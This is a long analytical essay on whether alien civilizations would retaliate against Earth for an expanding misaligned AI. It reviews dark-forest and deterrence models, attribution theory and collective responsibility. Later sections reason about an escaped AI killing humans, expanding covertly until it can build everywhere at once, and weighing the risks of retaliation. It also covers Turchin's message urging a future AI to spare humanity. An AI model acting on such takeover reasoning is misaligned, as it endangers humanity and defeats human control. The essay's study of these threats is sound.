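The philosopher Steven Firth replied in 2023 that the trap arises only because both sides try to avoid risk. According to Universe Today, he thinks both sides would gain more by cooperating and would probably know it. Any civilization we met would have evolved in the same physical universe, and it could hardly have developed advanced technology unless its members cooperated.

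Neither argument is about AI, and both change when applied to it. An AI's probes could stay in another civilization's star system and interact with it, which might solve the translation problem. But neighbouring civilizations could see the AI enclosing one star after another without translating anything. Firth infers cooperation from technology, and this inference is also weaker for a misaligned AI, which could have taken its technology from the people it killed.

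Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, propose a different way out of the trap. If we found one civilization nearby, they argue, there would probably be many more that we hadn't found. Since none of them had attacked us, some mechanism might be preventing attacks. If both sides reasoned this way, neither would expect the other to strike, so neither would strike first out of fear.

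Jebari and Asker leave the mechanism open, but an expansionist AI's risk of retaliation depends on it. If civilizations hold back because they fear witnesses, as Korhonen suggests, those witnesses might turn on an AI that attacks its neighbours. If they hold back because interstellar attacks rarely work, that protects the AI too. Centuries of expansion without resistance would be some evidence that no such mechanism exists, or that it doesn't apply to settling empty stars.

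### A strong civilization watching a weaker one grow

Kuusela and Roy (2024), in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap*, simulated a situation closer to that of an established power watching an AI. Two civilizations each have a technology level between 0 and 1 that rises along an S-shaped curve. The stronger civilization can destroy the weaker at once if the weaker is within reach, but the weaker may be about to overtake the stronger.

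In the simulation, a selfish civilization, which has no moral objection to attacking, always struck if it saw any chance that the other would overtake it. Kuusela and Roy also tested mildly moral civilizations, which consider attacking a tenth as bad as being destroyed themselves. Such a civilization never attacked if it treated the other as rational and knew that the other was also mildly moral. If it thought the other was equally likely to be selfish or mildly moral, it sometimes attacked, in up to about 23 percent of runs when it was fairly sure of being overtaken. The margin of error was almost 25 percentage points, so the exact figure is unreliable, but uncertainty about the other side's motives clearly made attacks possible.

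Kuusela and Roy don't mention AI, but a fast-growing AI with unknown goals would put an older civilization in much the same position as the one they model. Their results imply that the older civilization's scruples would only partly protect Earth. The model may overstate the danger, however. It assumes that any lead, however small, guarantees victory, but a power that had been near the limits of technology for millions of years would probably survive an AI that was only slightly ahead. It also leaves out the delays, survivors and witnesses that make attacks risky in Korhonen's account.

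### Deciding without knowing who else is there

In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Harvey Dam, a computer scientist at the University of Utah, compares sixteen treatments of the decision to strike first. Ten assume that every player knows who all the others are, so what each should do depends only on facts about those players. Dam objects that no civilization can be certain it has found all the others nearby, and one it has missed may see what it does and react. Chao Yu had made the point informally in 2015, writing that a hunter who shoots may attract better hunters.

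In Dam's model, a civilization has located one neighbour and wants to keep its ability to make decisions for as long as possible. It can strike the neighbour at every step, collaborate with it, or do neither. A step is long enough for a nearby civilization to notice an act and hit back, so for a neighbour 200 light years away it would last at least 400 years. Nobody attacks the civilization in the first step. In the n steps after that, unseen agents may attack the civilization, strike its neighbour, or help the civilization survive, either in reaction to its choice or regardless of it. No attack is certain to succeed, and the civilization cannot infer from its observations what the unseen agents would do.

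Dam begins by comparing two options as if nobody else existed. Let m be the advantage of the better option, measured in extra steps that the civilization can expect to survive. Let a be its chance of getting through a step in which nobody attacks it, and w the probability that an unseen agent acts. The better option is sure to remain better, whatever else the civilization believes about the unseen agents, only if

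w ≤ m / (m + a(n − 1))

The formula comes from the worst case. If no unseen agent acts, the civilization gains m steps by taking the better option. If one does act, it might destroy the civilization soon after that choice but would have protected it through every later step if the civilization had chosen differently. The civilization can lose at most a(n − 1) steps this way, so its expected gain is at least (1 − w)m − w·a(n − 1), which is positive as long as w is below the threshold. Since m is always smaller than a(n − 1), the threshold is below one half.

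Dam's main example is a neighbour that is certain to attack in every later step, with a 99 percent chance of killing the civilization each time. The civilization's strikes succeed 90 percent of the time, and it has a 90 percent chance of surviving any step in which nobody attacks it. With two later steps, the civilization is certain to be alive at the start of the opening step and 90 percent likely to be alive at the start of the next, whether or not it strikes. Its chance of reaching the last step is 0.9 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.99), or about 0.73, if it strikes, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.01, or about 0.008, if it does nothing. Adding the probabilities for the three steps gives 2.63 expected steps for striking and 1.91 for doing nothing, so m is 0.722. The threshold is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or 0.445.

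The table repeats the calculation for longer periods.

| Later steps | Expected steps if it strikes | Expected steps if it does nothing | a(n − 1) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.63 | 1.91 | 0.9 | 0.445 |
| 6 | 4.89 | 1.91 | 4.5 | 0.398 |
| 200 | 9.20 | 1.91 | 179.1 | 0.039 |

Over two hundred later steps, a 4 percent chance that an unseen agent acts is enough to leave it unsettled whether to strike, even when the target is certain to be an aggressor. The threshold is this low because the model allows for a perfect protector, which could keep a civilization alive for nearly two hundred steps. Without one, a civilization that faces a 10 percent risk in every step can expect to last only about nine, even if it strikes. If help could raise the chance of surviving a step only to 99 percent, the threshold would be about 8.6 percent by Dam's formula for limited help. With no help at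 all, it is 47.1 percent over two later steps and 47.4 percent over two hundred, so the length of the period hardly matters.

A civilization above the threshold may still be right to strike. If the unseen agents would act the same way whatever it did, and would never help it, striking a neighbour that is certain to attack is at least as good as doing nothing. Restraint is better only if the unseen agents would react badly to a strike or well to restraint. Dam writes that the results "recommend no course". They do show that an argument for striking based only on the known neighbour is incomplete unless unseen agents are unlikely to act.

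Delay strengthens such an argument. If no unseen agent is close enough for its reaction to arrive before step D, unseen agents have fewer steps in which to punish one choice or reward another, and n − D replaces n − 1 in the formula. With six later steps, the threshold against the aggressor rises from 0.398 to 0.453 if D is 2, 0.525 if D is 3, 0.623 if D is 4 and 0.768 if D is 5. But the civilization can't be certain that D is greater than 1, because a hidden agent may be nearby.

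Dam shows that a strike that attracts attention can sometimes reduce the danger to the attacker, through an effect called displacement. In the example, a strong hunter can make only one attack, which kills 99 percent of the time. If the civilization leaves a harmless neighbour alone, attacking the civilization is worth 0.891 to the hunter, more than the 0.847 it expects from its next best target. If the civilization strikes the neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak hunter, which attacks first with a 10 percent chance of success. The civilization is then less likely to still exist when the strong hunter's attack arrives, so attacking it is worth only 0.803, and the strong hunter chooses the other target. The civilization expects to survive for 4.87 of seven steps if it strikes and 1.97 if it does nothing. The example works only because the other target's value lies in a narrow range, but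 it proves that extra attention isn't always harmful.

Dam doesn't apply the model to an AI from Earth. An AI that attacked every inhabited system it reached would be close to the known aggressor in the example, and a civilization in its path would have a strong case for striking if it thought nobody else would act. But such an AI would threaten many civilizations at once, so an unseen third party would be more likely to act than in an ordinary quarrel between neighbours. Dam's model counts a third party's attack on the AI as acting. The more civilizations fear the AI, the harder it is for any one of them to show that it must strike the AI itself.

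Dam makes an exception for a civilization that knows that every option except one would destroy it. This exception would seldom apply to the AI's neighbours, because no attack in the model is certain to succeed.

Displacement could also protect the AI. A weak attack on its home system might lead a much stronger power not to attack, because it would expect the target to be gone before its own weapons arrived. This would require the stronger power to care only about what it destroyed itself, as Dam's hunters do. A power that simply wanted the AI gone might wait to see whether the weak attack had worked, then destroy whatever was left.

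### Other models of unseen attackers

Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau have also turned Liu's trilogy into a series of games. In one, according to Dam, several unidentified civilizations discover a planet and simultaneously decide whether to destroy it anonymously. Navarro and Pereau treat this as a volunteer's dilemma. Every civilization gains v if at least one destroys the planet, but each attacker loses c. As the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one attacks approaches 1 − c/v.

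If fighting would lose a civilization a tenth of the benefit, two civilizations will each hold back a tenth of the time, and the chance that at least one attacks is 99 percent. With a very large number of civilizations, the chance falls to 90 percent, because each relies more on the others. If fighting would lose each of them nine tenths of the benefit, it falls to 10 percent. Navarro and Pereau don't discuss AI, but the model is a natural way to think about powers that would each prefer someone else to fight one. It also implies that a crowded galaxy might leave a dangerous AI alone if the losses from fighting it were large enough.

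In another game, any player that reveals its position is destroyed at once, so hiding is always best. An expansionist AI would not last long under that rule. However, the rule leaves out travel time, which would allow a real AI to spread before a strike arrived.

In September 2026, Kwan Hong Tan published two models, which Dam also summarizes. The simpler one has only two civilizations, and one strikes the other when its suspicion crosses a threshold that depends on the characteristics of the pair. If the other is an AI, each system it seizes could raise the first civilization's suspicion until it crosses the threshold.

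Tan's second model simulates a galaxy in which civilizations arise and die out, and those that see an attack become more hostile. Tan found that a dark forest appeared under some conditions but not others. In such a galaxy, an AI's early conquests could make distant observers more dangerous to everyone, including human colonies that had no part in the conquests. But Tan built this reaction into the simulation as a rule, so the results can't show that real observers would react this way. The simulated attackers also consider only retaliation by the target, not by witnesses.

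### What the models leave out

Most of these models do not include a shared norm. Ou assumes that no authority can enforce agreements between civilizations, but shows that waiting would always be better than striking if an enforcer added a chance of at least q² that anyone who struck first would be destroyed. Here q is the probability that a strike succeeds. If strikes succeed 80 percent of the time, the enforcer would have to add at least a 64 percent chance of destruction, which would require it to be very capable.

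Two civilizations might also keep the peace without an enforcer if each expected the other to answer any attack with endless attacks. Ou's condition for this depends on how patient they are. Suppose that each gets 1 per round when both hold back, 2 when it attacks a neighbour that holds back, and nothing once both are attacking. Peace can last if the round-trip delay in years multiplied by the yearly discount rate is no more than about 0.69. For neighbours 200 light years apart, the discount rate would have to be below about 0.17 percent a year. A long-lived AI or an old civilization might well be that patient. But the victim of an attack must survive to retaliate, so this arrangement is useless against weapons that usually destroy their target.

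The models also leave out punishment for its own sake. Kuusela and Roy exclude it, arguing that a rational civilization wouldn't attack merely to retaliate. In Ou's model a surviving target always strikes back, but only because a fixed rule requires it, and the target gets no satisfaction from it. Dam lets unseen agents react to a strike but gives a motive only for those that simply want to destroy. The models therefore can't explain a late strike on Earth made purely as punishment.

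Finally, the models mostly assume that civilizations value survival above everything else. Ou accepts that a civilization might risk its survival for knowledge, beauty or moral principle, and that this would soften the more extreme conclusions. In Kuusela and Roy's model, for example, a small reluctance to kill was enough to stop mildly moral civilizations from attacking neighbours they trusted. Concern for others could also make an attack more likely. The universalist guardians that Baum and colleagues describe might accept a high risk of their own destruction to save ten other civilizations from an AI, so they could strike when a civilization that cared only about itself would wait.

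## Whether the response would fall on Earth

A power that decides to act against an AI from Earth must still choose its targets, and by then the AI's machines may be many light years from the people who built it. The power might attack Earth to punish the makers or to destroy a base that the AI still uses, or weapons meant for the machines might also kill people. The power might also see humans as the AI's first victims and try to rescue or avenge them.

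### What each route requires

Punishing the AI's makers requires the most of an attacker. It has to trace the AI to Earth, decide that people there were to blame, and expect some of them or their descendants to be alive. It also has to want to hurt them for what they did or to influence how others behave, since killing them wouldn't stop the probes that have already left.

An attacker might bomb Earth as a base even if it didn't blame humans for the AI, as long as it believed that the AI had factories, launchers or computers there and that losing them would weaken it. This is most plausible early in the AI's expansion. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, the machines take Mercury apart and orbit the Sun, so the most valuable targets would not be on Earth. But a distant attacker with information centuries out of date might hit every large body in the solar system to be safe.

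Such an attack could easily grow into a war against the AI's makers. Korhonen argues that enemies separated by interstellar distances could hardly agree on a peace or check that the other side was keeping it, so the only sure way to win is to exterminate the other species. An attacker that killed a billion people while trying to destroy launchers might decide that it had to kill the rest.

An attack on the AI could kill people simply because they live near the target. Korhonen warns that an aggressive branch of a species endangers its relatives, because "the retaliation is unlikely to be very selective". One reason to expect this is the power of the weapons. Korhonen estimates that a probe like Daedalus, a fusion-powered starship that British engineers designed in the 1970s, would release about 145 gigatons if it struck Earth at 0.12c, some 22 times Korhonen's figure for all the world's nuclear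 weapons. Nobody could use it to destroy a data centre and spare the city around it. Even a perfectly precise weapon might starve people if it disabled an AI that ran their farms and power grid.

### Humans as victims

The comment under *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* about a civilization in Andromeda preparing its defences also imagines that civilization surviving thanks to a human warning and avenging humanity in return. Another comment suggests that the message could ask for help as well. The essay adds that if humans send nothing, others may think they selfishly concealed the danger.

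A warning would be some evidence that humans had tried to protect other civilizations. It would also show that humans knew of the danger and kept building the AI, which anyone seeking to punish them would want to establish. The recipients might not believe the warning, because a hostile AI could send the same message to make Earth look harmless.

Revenge wouldn't help anyone the AI had already killed, and a war of revenge could reach the solar system. Rescue could do more good, but the rescuers would have to reach the survivors before the AI killed them or used them as hostages. Only an observer near the Sun could arrive in time to help people who were alive when the AI took over.

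A power could rescue humans out of self-interest. Humans who had lived through the takeover might know how the AI was designed and where it kept its machines, and they would have strong reasons to fight it. Rescue would also reduce Korhonen's problem of vengeful survivors, because people are much less likely to retaliate against a power that saved them than against one that bombed them.

### Tracing the expansion to its makers

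Attribution means working out who is responsible for an act. *Colder Wars* contrasts nuclear weapons, whose owners are always blamed, with comets that nobody can trace to an attacker. If Pakistan gave al-Qaeda a bomb, Branwen writes, the victim would still strike Pakistan. Every nuclear power knows that others will hold it responsible for any use of its weapons, "authorized or unauthorized".

An expanding AI leaves far more evidence than a single comet. Suppose its front leaves an unknown point at time t₀ and moves at speed v, and its machines take a time b to enclose each star. A star at distance d from that point then goes dim at

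t = t₀ + b + d/v

After correcting for light travel time, an observer could estimate the origin by comparing the dates for several stars. The unknowns are the origin's three coordinates, the speed, and the sum t₀ + b, so five well-placed stars are enough in principle. In practice, construction times would vary. If they vary by 50 years and the probes travel at 0.1c, each date misplaces the front by about 5 light years, roughly the distance between neighbouring stars. At 0.9c the error is 45 light years, and the observer would need about a hundred stars to average it down to 5. An AI could also deliberately mislead observers by leaving the nearest stars alone and starting its visible work from a base 50 light years away.

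All this identifies only a place, not who is responsible. *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) points out that naming the party ultimately responsible for an attack raises legal, policy and political questions as well as factual ones. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty. After a large attack on Estonia's internet in 2007, suspicion fell first on Russia, which denied responsibility, and the only person Estonia fined was one of its own citizens. Even when an attack comes from a military base, the victim may not know whether the government ordered it.

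Probes leaving Earth could belong to a government, a company, or a machine that had destroyed both. A distant power could tell which only if it had a watcher nearby, intercepted messages, or captured a probe that carried a record of its history.

The nuclear rule avoids this problem by holding a weapon's owner responsible no matter who ordered its use. This is reasonable because governments know the rule and can guard their arsenals. But the makers of a superintelligence can guard it only until it escapes, and nobody has told humans that such a rule applies to them.

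### Deterrence when blame is uncertain

Cyberattacks have led game theorists to study how deterrence works when the victim isn't sure whom to blame. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a model in which several potential attackers face one defender. At most one of them gets a chance to attack. The defender then sees an unreliable signal of what happened and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

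The defender can make three kinds of mistake. It can raise a false alarm, as American Democrats did in 2018 when they reported a hacking attempt that turned out to be a test by their party's Michigan branch. It can mistake an attack for an accident, as Iran did when the Stuxnet computer worm was wrecking its centrifuges. And it can misidentify the attacker, as American investigators did in 1998 when they blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel had carried out. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to come from.

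In the model, the defender gains something by retaliating but incurs a penalty if the suspect is innocent. If the gain is a quarter of the penalty, the defender retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure of the suspect's guilt. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects the others less, so they attack more too. Baliga and colleagues illustrate this with the 2018 Winter Olympics, where, according to American officials, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses because North Korea was already a prime suspect.

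Applied to space, this result means that Earth could suffer for attacks that neither humans nor their AI had made. Suppose that only Earth's AI and one other civilization could have carried out an anonymous attack, and that the evidence fits both equally well. If they were equally likely to attack, the victim would put the chance of guilt at 50 percent for each, and if it required 75 percent certainty to retaliate, it would strike neither. If the AI were nine times as likely to attack, the victim would be 90 percent sure of the AI's guilt and would strike it. The other civilization could then attack without much fear of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues also find that attackers prefer to imitate rivals who are more aggressive and whose attacks are easier to detect and attribute, and an openly expanding AI fits both descriptions.

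Better evidence wouldn't always strengthen deterrence. Deterrence improves when the defender raises fewer false alarms, or when it detects more attacks and can identify the attackers. But an attack that the defender notices and can't attribute to anyone may weaken deterrence more than one it misses, because it spreads suspicion without leading to retaliation. In one example, investigators discover a piece of code that only one attacker uses, but only in some of its work. An attack without the code now looks less likely to be that attacker's, so the defender hesitates to retaliate, and the chance of an attack rises from one in four to one in three.

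These results depend on the defender caring whether it hits the innocent. A defender that loses nothing by destroying the wrong planet has no reason to wait until it is 75 percent sure it has the right one.

Edwards and colleagues consider a different uncertainty, which is whether the victim can hurt the attacker at all. In their "blame game", an attacker is vulnerable if blame or retaliation would harm it. A victim that can't tell should respond if it puts the probability of vulnerability, v, above

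(C − n) / (g + C)

Here g is what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker, C is what it loses by blaming one it can't hurt, and n is what it loses by doing nothing. If g is 1, C is 4 and n is 1, the threshold is 0.6. If n rises to 3, the threshold falls to 0.2. A civilization under growing pressure to respond would therefore act on weaker evidence, and once n reached C, it would always respond.

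A victim that knows it can't hurt the attacker may still respond if doing nothing would be worse, for example because its own people demand action. If doing nothing would do the victim little harm, it does better to tolerate the attack, as Syria did when Israel destroyed its unfinished nuclear facility. In this model, an attacker that isn't vulnerable always attacks, however good the victim's evidence is.

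A strike on Earth would hurt the AI only if the AI still needed the planet or cared about the people on it. A loyal AI would be vulnerable, as would the humans directing it. A misaligned AI with bases around other stars probably would not be, and the strike would fall on people who couldn't call the AI back.

### Whether the makers would deserve it

The moral case against the makers begins with negligence. Developers who build a machine knowing that it might escape and consume inhabited star systems are taking a foreseeable risk with other people's lives, and they expect to profit if the machine works. *Warning Aliens* describes humanity as wagering the future of every living world in its region of the cosmos, none of which agreed to the risk.

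Extending this blame from the developers to humanity requires a theory of collective responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005, revised 2022) surveys the main ones. Joel Feinberg considered groups whose members all have the same fault, but only one member's fault happens to cause harm. Many people would blame the whole group, because the others were merely lucky. If ten companies took the same gamble with superintelligence and one lost control, the other nine would be like these lucky members. Governments that encouraged them might be too, but a farmer who had never heard of the companies would not.

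Virginia Held argued that strangers who watch a beating they could have stopped together may be responsible for failing to organize themselves. Humans who saw the danger of superintelligence and never agreed to halt it resemble these bystanders. But eight billion people in rival countries are much harder to organize than a few people on a street. For Violetta Igneski, the duty to act depends on whether there is evidence that the group can prevent the harm, and whether its members know this or ought to. It is far from clear that humanity as a whole meets either condition.

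In 1948, H. D. Lewis rejected collective responsibility altogether, calling it "barbarous" because only individuals can be guilty, and only for what they themselves believed to be wrong. Peter French accepts it for organized groups but not for mere collections of people. A company or a state can make decisions and carry them out, but humanity has no body that decides on its behalf. French adds that an organized group can be to blame without each of its members being to blame. Jan Narveson thinks responsibility shrinks as membership becomes less voluntary, and membership in humanity isn't voluntary, since people are born into it and can't leave.

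The delay weakens the case further, because a strike from 200 light years away would hit people at least sixteen generations removed from the makers. Linda Radzik argues that people can be responsible for a past injustice if they benefit from it. Janna Thompson replies that benefiting from a harm isn't the same as causing it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that benefiting might make people responsible for letting the harm continue. On this view, descendants who lived off the AI's conquests and kept the probes running would share the blame for the later conquests, if not for the first launch, but descendants whom the AI kept powerless would not. If the AI had killed everyone, there would be no beneficiaries to blame, and the makers would already have suffered worse than most punishments.

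Philosophers also increasingly write about forward-looking responsibility, which concerns who should repair a harm and prevent another, regardless of who was at fault. Survivors of a misaligned AI might have a duty to tell its other victims what they knew about its design and to help fight it. A power that accepted this view would have a reason to keep the survivors alive.

An established power need not share any of these views. If its members never disagreed with one another, it might find the idea of an innocent minority hard to understand.

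### Liability for launched objects

Under human space law, states are already responsible for machines they didn't build. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes them responsible for their nationals' activities in space, including the activities of private companies, which states must authorize and continually supervise. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972) adds detailed rules.

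The Convention defines a launching state as one that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If a government procured the launch of probes from another country's spaceport, both countries would be launching states. If the object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, the launching state must pay even if it did nothing wrong. If it damages another state's spacecraft in space, the launching state pays only if it or someone it is responsible for was at fault. States that launch together are each liable for the full amount.

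The Convention doesn't cover damage to an alien planet, but one can extend its logic. People on the ground have not taken on the risks of spaceflight, which is a good reason to compensate them regardless of fault. Inhabitants of another planet are in the same position. By analogy, Earth would be liable for harm to them even if its engineers had not been negligent, while liability for a collision between two civilizations' probes would depend on fault.

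The analogy doesn't support an attack on Earth, however. Compensation under the Liability Convention should restore the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage. If the two states can't settle a claim within a year, either can ask for a three-member commission to decide it. Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention (1972)* records a single claim, by Canada in 1978, after the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across the country's north. The Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars. Soviet citizens who had never heard of the satellite indirectly paid part of this, but each paid very little. Strict liability is tolerable partly because a state can divide a debt among so many people, which is impossible with the destruction of a planet.

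The Convention also excludes claims by the launching state's own nationals. If a country's AI killed some of that country's citizens on the way into space, their families could claim nothing under it. An established power that reasoned this way would count humans as part of the launching side even if the AI's first victims were human.

### Whether punishing the makers could deter anyone

Baliga and colleagues mention three benefits that a victim might get from retaliating: disrupting an attack that is still under way, earning a reputation that prevents later ones, and satisfying a desire for vengeance. To disrupt the AI's expansion, a power has to hit machines that the AI still needs, which may be far from its makers. To earn a reputation, it needs others to observe the retaliation. It can satisfy a desire for vengeance without hitting those machines or being observed.

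The makers can't learn from a punishment that destroys them, so it could only teach other civilizations that are advanced enough to understand it but have not yet built such an AI. This stage may be short. According to one comment under *Warning Aliens*, a civilization has only a couple of centuries between inventing radio and either destroying itself or growing wiser. If a new civilization arises in the galaxy every year, the optimistic rate that Crawford considers, and the stage lasts 200 years, the news would reach about 200 civilizations at that stage. If one arises every 100,000 years, the expected number is 0.002, so there would almost certainly be no civilization to learn from the punishment.

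A power that wanted to deter would therefore do better to announce its rule continually. Even if a civilization arose only every 100,000 years, a broadcast that lasted ten million years could reach about a hundred of them at the stage when it mattered. In Baliga and colleagues' model, too, a defender deters more attacks if it can commit itself in advance. But the defender shouldn't promise more retaliation in every case, and may do best to retaliate less when the evidence is especially ambiguous. It should reserve any extra severity for the attackers who are easiest to deter, who need not be the most aggressive.

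Humans have received no warning that releasing an expansionist AI would bring retaliation. This is weak evidence that no nearby power is trying to deter the makers of dangerous AIs, because people have searched only a little and a watcher might value secrecy more than deterrence. It is not evidence against the existence of a power that would attack out of vengeance or self-defence, since neither motive requires a warning.

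Threatening one party over another's acts can work on Earth under the right conditions. In 2008, Islamic Jihad fired rockets at Israel from Gaza, which its rival Hamas governed. Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable for every attack from the territory. Edwards and colleagues think the threat was credible and say that Hamas has usually restrained Islamic Jihad since. Hamas had heard the warning, could control the attackers, and had more to lose from retaliation than it gained from the attacks. Before releasing an AI, its makers might likewise be able to control it and have more to lose from retaliation than they would gain from its acts. Once it escaped, they could no longer control it, so a warning that reached them then would be useless.

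If humans did know of such a rule, its unfairness might make it more effective. The philosopher Larry May argues that people who see their moral standing as tied to their group's are less likely to ignore evils that only collective effort can stop. Likewise, if everyone on Earth expected to die for one company's recklessness, they would all have a reason to stop the company.

The AI's makers might also work out for themselves that somebody could punish them for building it. But they could equally imagine a power that would punish humans for failing to expand, or for refusing to build a machine it wanted as an ally. Without evidence about which power exists, they have little reason to act on either threat.

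### Four cases

If the AI has killed everyone, no one is left to punish or rescue. An attack on Earth would destroy only the remaining life, the ruins, and whatever records the AI had kept. A friendly power might use those records, including stored genomes, to bring humans back. But a distant attacker might not know that humans were extinct. It could see machines spreading from the Sun, assume that their makers were still in charge, and attack Earth to punish them.

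Humans who survived under the AI's control would have the least influence over what happens. They couldn't stop the expansion, so punishing them would be unjust to nearly all of them and would not slow the AI. But they would live among its machines, and any of the three routes could kill them. From a distance they would also look like people directing the AI, because an observer would see an inhabited planet and a growing swarm in both cases. With the figures used above for the blame game, a power that thought the two cases equally likely would hold back if doing nothing meant a loss of 1 and strike if it meant a loss of 3. Precise weapons would help them only if the power also knew they were captives and found a way to keep them alive without the AI.

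The case for punishing humans is strongest if they direct the AI. A threat against them could also work, because they are vulnerable and could order the probes to stop. A power that wanted the expansion to end would therefore have good reason to send a demand first, although it might wait centuries to see whether they had complied. But the people giving the orders might be a few officials or the owners of one company. Children, dissidents and most of the public would be no more responsible than the AI's captives, but a weapon that struck the whole planet would kill them too.

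The last case is a human colony that opposed the project from the start, refused to host the AI's launchers and perhaps tried to destroy them. The colony would be innocent under almost any account of collective responsibility. Karl Jaspers thought that people share guilt for crimes if they fail to do whatever they can to resist them, but these colonists did what they could. They would still share a species, an origin and much of their technology with the AI's makers. If they lived around a nearby star, an observer who traced the expansion might mistake their settlement for one of the AI's first conquests.

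Korhonen gives such a colony two reasons to fight the AI. The AI competes for the same places to live, and it may provoke a war that kills the colony's relatives as well. If the fighting were visible from other stars, it would also be the colony's best evidence of innocence, though observers might mistake it for a fight between two expanding machines from the same planet. If a defender required 75 percent certainty of guilt, the colonists could escape deliberate punishment by creating more than 25 percent doubt. They could still be hit by a weapon aimed at the AI's base on the next moon.

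## Whether fear of a response would restrain the AI

A superintelligence would understand the danger of retaliation at least as well as humans do. If attacking its neighbours were likely to get it destroyed, it could work that out and leave them alone. On this view the danger is small, because any AI capable of starting an interstellar war would also be prudent enough to avoid one.

A remark by Bostrom supports this objection. He thinks superintelligences would presumably recognize the reasons for respecting cosmic norms and "may be expected to comply" insofar as those reasons are prudential. Moral reasons might influence only an AI that cared about morality for its own sake, but even a paperclip maximizer would respect a border if crossing it would mean fewer paperclips in the long run.

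The AI would protect its own goals, which may have nothing to do with Earth. A misaligned AI with bases around other stars would avoid acts that endangered its own machines, but not acts that endangered only its makers. Fear of retaliation should restrain a loyal AI more, because it would care about its makers as well as its machines.

The AI's self-interested caution might not last either. Bostrom points out that some prudential reasons depend on uncertainty, so a better-informed civilization might no longer have them. A new AI that doesn't know whether it is the strongest power in the region has reason to favour rules that protect the weak. If it explores the galaxy for 100,000 years and finds nobody stronger, that reason disappears.

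### When an AI would take the risk

An AI might decide that the risk of retaliation was too small to matter. Humans have seen no sign of an established power, and an AI with telescopes around several stars could search far more thoroughly and still find nothing. It might be right that nobody was there, or it might have missed a well-hidden watcher.

It might also believe the danger is real and expand anyway. Suppose an AI can keep half the stars within its reach by stopping at a border, or try for all of them and risk losing everything. If it values every star equally, it does better on average by continuing whenever the chance of losing everything is below 50 percent. If half the stars would give it 99 percent of the value of having them all, it should continue only if that chance is below 1 percent. So the AIs that most want to expand are the hardest to deter.

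Fear could even make an AI expand faster. While all its machines are in one solar system, a single attack might destroy it. Suppose it thinks that a hidden watcher has a 1 percent chance of destroying it in any given year, and that scattering its probes would provoke an attack with a 10 percent chance of success but make it safe afterwards. Waiting eleven years is then riskier than launching at once. This reasoning fails if the watcher would attack only after a launch, and the AI may have no way to tell whether that is the case. An AI with rivals on Earth also has reason to hurry, because a competitor might take the stars it left alone.

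Finally, an AI could try to expand unnoticed by sending small machines that did not dim the stars and stayed away from inhabited systems. This would be real restraint while it lasted, since most of each star's energy would go unused. But the machines could wait until they had reached thousands of systems and then start building everywhere at once. If another civilization found them before then, they would look like preparations for an attack.

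### Turchin's message to the AI

Turchin (2017) entered *Message to Any Future AI* for an AI alignment prize and put it online so that any future AI could read it. The 2021 version gives around forty arguments for not exterminating humanity. It is mainly for a "young" AI, one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent and still has to worry about human opponents and other AIs. A mature superintelligence could think of the same arguments unaided, but by then it might already have killed everyone.

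Turchin writes that if aliens are already in the solar system, they probably have rules of conduct and might punish an AI for killing humans. Turchin puts the probability that they are here below 1 percent. Another argument is based on a proposed bargain in which humans create the AI and it treats them well in return. Distant observers, including aliens, would take its conduct as evidence of whether they could trust it.

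Turchin relies more on the possibility that the AI is in a simulation, which he considers more likely than not if one accepts Bostrom's reasoning. He builds on a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson, who promised that if humans built a friendly AI, it would simulate the rogue AIs they might have built instead and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A real rogue AI couldn't be sure that it wasn't one of the simulated ones. This threat doesn't require aliens, but Turchin notes that the rogue AI might doubt that anyone could carry it out.

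These arguments resemble Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Turchin considers two standard objections. The first is that an AI might ignore all very small probabilities, since otherwise anyone could control it by inventing an enormous threat. The second is that for every imaginary power that would punish an AI for killing humans, one can imagine another that would reward it. Turchin replies to the second objection that killing humanity is irreversible, while an AI that spares humans can still kill them later. This reply is good only if the AI can wait without risking that humans use the time to stop it.

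Turchin also estimates the resources an AI would need to keep humans alive. By his figures, the International Space Station has a mass of about 50 tonnes per crew member, and he assumes that an AI could manage with 10. Housing ten billion people would then take 100 billion tonnes. Earth's mass is 60 billion times greater, and Earth makes up about half the easily available solid material in the inner solar system, so the AI would need less than one part in 100 billion of that material. Turchin asks it to devote a millionth of its resources to humans. If it controlled the galaxy, that would be the energy of 100,000 stars.

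If the AI values all resources equally and would lose only resources by sparing its makers, even a one-in-a-billion chance that somebody would destroy it for killing them is enough reason to spare them. Giving up expansion would mean losing nearly everything it could ever have. Fear of a response is therefore much more likely to make an AI keep humans alive than to stop it from expanding.

Sparing humans also doesn't require sparing Earth. Turchin warns that an AI rushing to enclose the Sun might dismantle the planet, although he suggests that asteroids would be easier to mine and that Earth might be worth keeping for the information it holds. He estimates about a 1 percent chance that his message, or a better one, would make an unsafe AI safer.

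### Preserving progenitors

A more recent online essay develops the idea of sparing humans into a general policy, which it calls "preserve progenitors". The argument works even if no aliens exist, as long as the AI thinks it might one day meet someone who cares how it treated its makers. This could be an alien AI that is loyal to its own makers and regards any AI that killed its makers as a ruthless maximizer. It might attack such an AI, or refuse to trade or form alliances with it. If Hanson and colleagues are right that expanding civilizations will meet within a few hundred million years, a long-lived AI should expect to be judged this way.

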